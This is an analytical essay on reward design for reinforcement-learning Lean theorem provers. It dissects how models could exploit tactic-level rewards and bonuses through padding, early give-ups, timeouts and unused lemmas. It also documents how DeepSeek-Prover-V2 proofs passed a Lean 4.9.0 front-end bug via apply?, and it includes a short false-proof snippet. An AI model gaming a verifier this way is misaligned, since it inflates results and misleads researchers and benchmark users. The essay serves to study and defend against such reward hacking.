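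Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and it usually falls as the model becomes surer of its choices. Kim and Yun take the combined run's lower entropy as a sign of a more decisive model. They argue against mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing nearly the same output, because proof length stayed stable. But a model could write the same proof every time without changing the average proof length.

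Pass rates at two budgets are a better check for loss of variety, because a model that repeats itself gains little from more attempts. On MiniF2F-test, going from 32 to 64 attempts helped the combined and binary versions of STP-Lean almost equally. On ProofNet-test, it added 0.4 points for the combined version and 1.6 for the binary one. The combined version's smaller gain there is consistent with a loss of variety, but the difference is only about two theorems.

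The curves are also heavily smoothed, with a factor of 0.99, so each plotted value depends mostly on earlier ones. This makes slow trends easier to see but hides sudden drops and spikes. The plots can therefore support a claim that one run learned faster or further than another, but they show little about how erratic each run was.

### Crediting each tactic with later scores

Of the versions Kim and Yun report, the one that also credits each tactic with later scores was the most clearly unstable. They attribute this partly to the lack of a second network to keep the credits on a common scale.

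With a plain sum, the first tactic would get a credit of 20 in an accepted proof of 20 tactics and 2 in an accepted proof of two. The whole-proof advantage in a group with one success is only +1.73. Long accepted proofs would therefore dominate the updates, and update sizes would vary sharply from one group to the next.

An appendix plots the binary reward, entropy and length for this version beside those of the main scheme, but the text does not describe the differences. This version's final pass rates were within 0.7 points of the binary run's in all four comparisons, lower in three and higher in one. "Unstable" here seems to mean that optimization was noisy and produced a somewhat worse model.

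### A collapse caused by averaging

Leanabell-Prover-V2's training collapsed when Ji and colleagues replaced DAPO's loss, which weights every token equally, with GRPO's, which averages within each answer. They describe no change to the reward, so the reward does not seem to have caused the collapse.

Averaging within answers gives each token in a 16,000-token answer a sixteenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. Ji and colleagues argue that this reduces what the model can learn from long reasoning.

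*HPO* points to another effect of this kind of averaging. Long wrong answers receive smaller penalties per token than short ones, so training does less to discourage verbose failures. If that had caused the collapse, the answers should have become longer before the reward fell. Ji and colleagues plot answer length for the collapsed run but don't discuss it.

If the team had changed the reward and the averaging together in this experiment, they might have blamed the reward for the collapse. The experiment also suggests that Kim and Yun's result would be harder to extend, because adding tactic scores to a model that reasons for 16,000 tokens would probably require a different loss as well.

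Training of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B looked healthy with the token-weighted loss. The reward rose, entropy declined slowly, and the model came to use Lean's feedback on almost every theorem. The average validation score also rose, though the team had sampled the validation set from the training data.

Those curves were a poor guide to the final result, because the run was stable but did not produce a better prover. On ProverBench, a set of 325 formal problems from competitions and textbooks, the trained model scored 47.8% at pass@32, compared with 49.0% for the model it started from. At pass@128 it scored 48.7%, compared with 50.8%.

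### What the papers mean by "stable"

Ji and colleagues call training stable if it doesn't collapse. They also credit stability to excluding Lean's messages from the loss, so that the model isn't trained to predict text it didn't write. They report no run without this exclusion.

Kim and Yun mostly use "stable" to describe results, meaning that their gains appear across most models, benchmarks and numbers of attempts. They also say that training on outcomes alone "often lacks stability", and support this with the binary runs on the DeepSeek model, which did not improve on ProofNet-test. That shows a weak gain but doesn't show that the runs were erratic. In an appendix, they claim "more stable training" for the tactic scores without naming a measure of stability.

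A third meaning of stability is that training again with a different random seed gives a similar model. Neither team reports testing this. Nie and colleagues trained each method with seven seeds at a group size of four, and the more accurate method varied more. Results ranged from 26.5% to 30.6% with the standard advantage and from 64.6% to 90.1% with the fixed reference, a spread of 25.5 points. They used a different task, and the gap between the methods was so large that one run of each would have shown which was better. The gaps between provers are much smaller. If prover training varied by even a tenth as much, the spread would be about 2.6 points, more than the largest gain that Kim and Yun found from adding tactic scores to the binary reward.

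## What the ablations show about reward exploitation

Neither Kim and Yun nor Ji and colleagues measured reward exploitation. They report pass rates and training curves, but they don't estimate how often a model raised its reward without proving more theorems, and they don't inspect accepted proofs for steps that do nothing. Ren and colleagues report no such check in their main text either. Exploitation could have happened in any of these runs without being reported.

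Kim and Yun come closest to testing for reward exploitation, because they plot the binary reward and the tactic score separately. A widening gap between such curves is a common sign of exploitation, but these two can hardly separate, because a tactic scores above zero only in an accepted proof. They also report that average proof length stayed stable under every reward, and conclude that the gains don't come from trivially longer outputs. That is a weak test, since a model could replace useful tactics with useless ones of the same length.

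Provers also write useless steps when no reward encourages them. Before reinforcement learning, STP-Lean wrote a failed proof of the 1960 Olympiad problem that ended with a line meant to close the last goal, followed by nine copies of `<;> assumption`, which had no goals left to work on. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's long proof of the 1992 Olympiad problem states the same three facts about p, q and r three times in twelve lines, in a passage that Floris van Doorn quoted in the Lean community's public chat. Another community member compiled the MiniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released and saw many warnings about unused tactics and variables.

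An audit would therefore have to compare the share of useless steps under different rewards. A first version would take little work, because Lean can already flag a tactic that does nothing or never runs. It would miss valid steps that don't contribute to the proof, such as the nine substitutions in `imo_2019_p1`. Without an audit, we have to infer from each reward's rules what it could encourage.

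### Loopholes in the tactic scores

Kim and Yun's scheme closes the most obvious loophole, because a model can't earn reward by filling a failed proof with valid lines. But the scheme still gives some failed proofs a higher reward than others.

The model can reduce the penalty by giving up early. When all four proofs in a group fail, starting another tactic adds a penalty of 0.05 or 0.10, and ending the proof adds none. On the "p and q" theorem, the attempt with the wrong last line gets a total penalty of 0.25, while an attempt that stops after `constructor` gets 0.10. A proof containing only the placeholder `sorry` would probably get 0.05, because `sorry` raises a warning and not an error. On theorems that the model can't prove, training therefore pushes slightly towards short, unambitious attempts.

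Letting a proof time out is penalized even less. Tactics in a proof that runs past the 15-second limit score 0, so they get an advantage of 0 in a group where every proof fails. A sound tactic in any other proof in that group gets −0.05. The model could learn to call slow automation, such as `nlinarith` with many hints, on theorems it has little chance of proving. The incentive is small, and a proof that times out can never earn the reward for success. Kim and Yun tested several time limits but don't report what share of proofs timed out under each reward, which would show whether this happened.

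In accepted proofs, the tactic score instead encourages padding. In a group of four with one accepted proof, it adds 0.75 to the binary reward's +1.73 on the first token of every tactic in that proof, even a pointless line such as `have h1 : True := trivial`. The combined reward therefore reinforces the start of a useless tactic about 43% more strongly than the binary reward alone. GRPO's averaging partly offsets this, because padding reduces the weight of every token in the proof.

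These incentives may also explain why the length curve was flat. Failed proofs could have become shorter while accepted ones became longer, leaving the average unchanged. Separate curves for accepted and failed proofs would show whether this happened.

### What happens if every accepted tactic earns credit

Suppose a developer gave a reward of 0.1 for each tactic that Lean accepts and 1 for a verified proof. A group of four attempts at the "p and q" theorem contains a correct proof, two genuine attempts that each have three sound tactics and a wrong last line, and one attempt that writes twelve `have` lines proving "True" and then stops.

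| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | First-token advantage under Kim and Yun's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, four tactics | 1.4 | +1.19 | +2.48 |
| Wrong last line (two attempts) | 0.3 | −0.99 | −0.88 for the sound tactics |
| Twelve pointless lines, goal untouched | 1.2 | +0.79 | −0.88 |

The padded attempt proves nothing, yet training makes it more likely and the honest failures less likely. With twenty lines, it would get a reward of 2.0, more than the correct proof. If the fourth attempt had been another honest failure, the padded attempt's advantage would be +1.73, the same as that of a lone verified proof under the binary reward. Kim and Yun's scheme gives the pointless lines the same negative advantage as the sound tactics in the honest failures.

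None of the three teams trained a whole-proof model with positive credit in failed proofs. LeanListener comes closest, with a positive reward for every valid tactic, but its tactics were scored one at a time along human proofs during training, so the model could not accumulate credit by padding. The measured cases of padding during training come from outside theorem proving, where models exploited learned step scores and software agents repeated worthless commands.

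### Loopholes in bonuses and plans

Ji and colleagues give their bonuses only for verified proofs, so a model has to prove the theorem before it can raise its reward by changing how the proof looks.

- **Tactic count.** As printed, the formula pays 1.0 for each tactic, so one pointless `have` line is worth about as much as proving the theorem. The limit of 16,000 tokens leaves room for roughly a thousand such lines. DAPO also lacks the protection that GRPO's averaging gives.
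- **Automation.** The score is an average over tactics. Calling `simp` where a plain `exact` would do raises it, although the theorem and the argument stay the same.
- **Open goals.** The score has a floor of zero, so opening a needless goal costs nothing. Closing one of two goals then scores 0.5.

The automation and open-goal bonuses were followed by slightly lower pass rates. Exploitation could explain the drops, but chance could easily produce differences of one and three theorems. Ji and colleagues don't plot the bonuses during training or print proofs from these runs. If the model had exploited the printed tactic-count formula, its proofs should have become much longer, but they don't report proof lengths for that run.

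Ren and colleagues' consistency reward checks whether the lemmas in the plan appear in the finished proof. A proof can include them without using them:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  have h1 : p := h.1
  have h2 : p ∨ q := Or.inl h1
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

If the plan consisted of `h1` and `h2`, this proof would avoid the penalty, although the last line needs neither lemma. The model could also learn to plan only lemmas that are trivial to prove. A stricter rule would delete each planned lemma in turn and check whether the proof still passes, which would take one more run of Lean per lemma.

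### The Cardinal.toNat proofs

The best-documented exploit in a Lean prover involved the binary verdict. Ren and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model, writing proofs without reasoning in words, solved 13 PutnamBench problems that their 671-billion-parameter model had not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62 of the 658 problems in that release. They describe the result as skill discovery by reinforcement learning. The small model's proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, library names for working with the sizes of sets, which did not appear in the large model's output.

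Oddly, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved more problems without reasoning (23) than with it (11), and more than the large model solved without reasoning (16). Yet on ProofNet-test, the small model without reasoning scored lowest of the four combinations of model and mode.

The two sample proofs in the paper both contain `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a fact that fits the goal. Members of the Lean community, including Jason Rute, tested them in early May 2025 and found that neither was a complete proof. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) told DeepSeek's team that at least three published proofs were faulty, the two from PutnamBench and one from MiniF2F. He traced the faulty proofs to a bug in the front end of Lean 4.9.0, the part that turns code into a proof object for the kernel to check. The kernel was sound.

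The fault required both a suppressed error message and an error that stopped Lean from recording the theorem. When `apply?` finds nothing that closes the goal, it fills the gap with a hidden `sorry`. Lean normally warns about this, but in versions up to 4.12.0 an unsuccessful `apply?` could suppress later warnings and errors. `Cardinal.toNat` could cause the recording error by leaving open which universe, or level in Lean's hierarchy of types, the proof used. With the error message suppressed, Lean reported no problem and never sent the theorem to the kernel.

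Thomas Zhu, another member of the Lean community, reduced the trick to a few words. `Type*` leaves a universe open in the same way:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

"False" has no proof, but the affected versions printed no error.

Huajian Xin, who worked on both DeepSeek provers, wrote in the same chat that the checker for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 relied on Lean's messages, and that V2 should have used the same mechanism. If so, the faulty proofs received the same verdict as real ones.

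Ren and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the new technique, but their account of the training suggests that it came from expert iteration. Their reinforcement-learning stage improved the mode that reasons in words, whereas the odd proofs came from the mode that doesn't. The small model learned that mode from proofs collected in expert iteration, which adds any faulty proof that the checker accepts to the training data. The faulty MiniF2F proof fits this explanation because its problem is in the validation half, which the team used in its training curriculum.

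It is less clear how many of the 13 extra solutions were faulty. Zhu strongly suspected that every proof using `Cardinal.toNat` was faulty, and Rute called the pattern especially suspicious. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, who took the chat to suggest that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense", but the testers had not established that. They had seen only the two printed proofs, and an indentation error in one kept Zhu from reproducing it. PutnamBench's maintainer, George Tsoukalas, had received the rest and was still verifying them on May 5. In a check of the axioms behind the released MiniF2F proofs, only the known faulty one failed, so the fault doesn't appear to affect the reported 88.9% on MiniF2F-test.

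### Why a denser reward would not have helped

Any reward based on the checker's verdict inherits the checker's mistakes. Kim and Yun's scheme would give a score of 1 to every tactic in a wrongly accepted proof, including `apply?`. Selecting solvable theorems doesn't remove the problem, because a theorem that the model "proves" only because of the checker's mistake looks solvable.

A participant in the Lean community chat wondered why the model hadn't used the trick more often, since it works on any theorem. One possible reason is that a faulty proof gains little advantage on theorems the model often proves, because the valid proofs are rewarded too, whereas on a theorem it can't prove, only the faulty proof gets any reward. The exploit would then appear mainly on hard problems, which is consistent with the 13 extra solutions being to problems that the much larger model had failed to solve.

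The fault could also have affected the ablations. Both teams used Lean 4.9.0, and Ji and colleagues used the same testing environment as the DeepSeek provers. They also trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the model that had produced the faulty PutnamBench proofs. Neither paper mentions screening proofs for `apply?`. There is no evidence that faulty proofs affected either set of results, but the differences between rewards are so small that three extra faulty proofs under one reward would be enough to produce them.

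### Checks that would have caught it

Rute went through the checks that a prover team could have run on the faulty proofs.

| Check | Result in Lean 4.9.0 |
|---|---|
| Compile the file and read Lean's messages | passes |
| Recheck the recorded theorems with `lean4checker` | finds no fault, because Lean never recorded the theorem |
| List the theorem's axioms with `#print axioms` | fails, because the theorem doesn't exist |
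| Compare the file with a reference copy of the theorem | fails, because the theorem is missing |

He calls `lean4checker` the gold standard in general, but on its own it would have missed this fault. Zhu found nearly the reverse problem in Lean 4.19.0, where `#print axioms` could report that an unfinished proof relied on no axioms, although compiling the file produced an error. A careful checker therefore needs to combine several of these tests. Another participant in the chat recommended also using the safest available check during training, even though it is slower, because repairing a model afterwards wastes the computation already used to train it.

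Upgrading Lean fixes known faults but doesn't rule out new ones. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1 that let Lean mark a very short "proof" of that theorem as checked. Whole-proof models are especially able to find such faults because they write arbitrary Lean code. Participants in the Lean community chat suggested that a model might redefine a symbol used in the theorem or run operating-system commands from the file. A step prover that can submit only single tactics has fewer options, but it still isn't safe, as *NanoProof*'s 12 incorrect proofs show.

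### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker would reward proofs of badly written theorems. For example, a theorem that assumes x is greater than 3 and less than 2 is vacuously true, because its assumptions contradict each other and a model can prove any conclusion from them. Rute reports that ProverBench contained false and vacuously true problems, and that the version of MiniF2F released by Numina contained many of both.

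The same can happen in training. Ji and colleagues used a language model to translate problems into Lean. Their pass-rate filter removes most false statements, because the prover can't prove them, but it can let through a vacuous statement if the contradiction in its hypotheses takes some effort to find. The prover then earns the full reward for finding a translation error.

*ProofGate* (2026) argues that published pass rates mix up whether a proof is genuine, whether the Lean statement matches the intended problem, and whether the problem is vacuous. It applies four checks to 635 released MiniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B: a kernel-level inspection of axioms, a scan for banned tactics, a search for counterexamples, and a score for how well the Lean statement matches the original. None of them counts steps that do nothing, so a genuine proof of the right statement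 could pass all four and still be padded.
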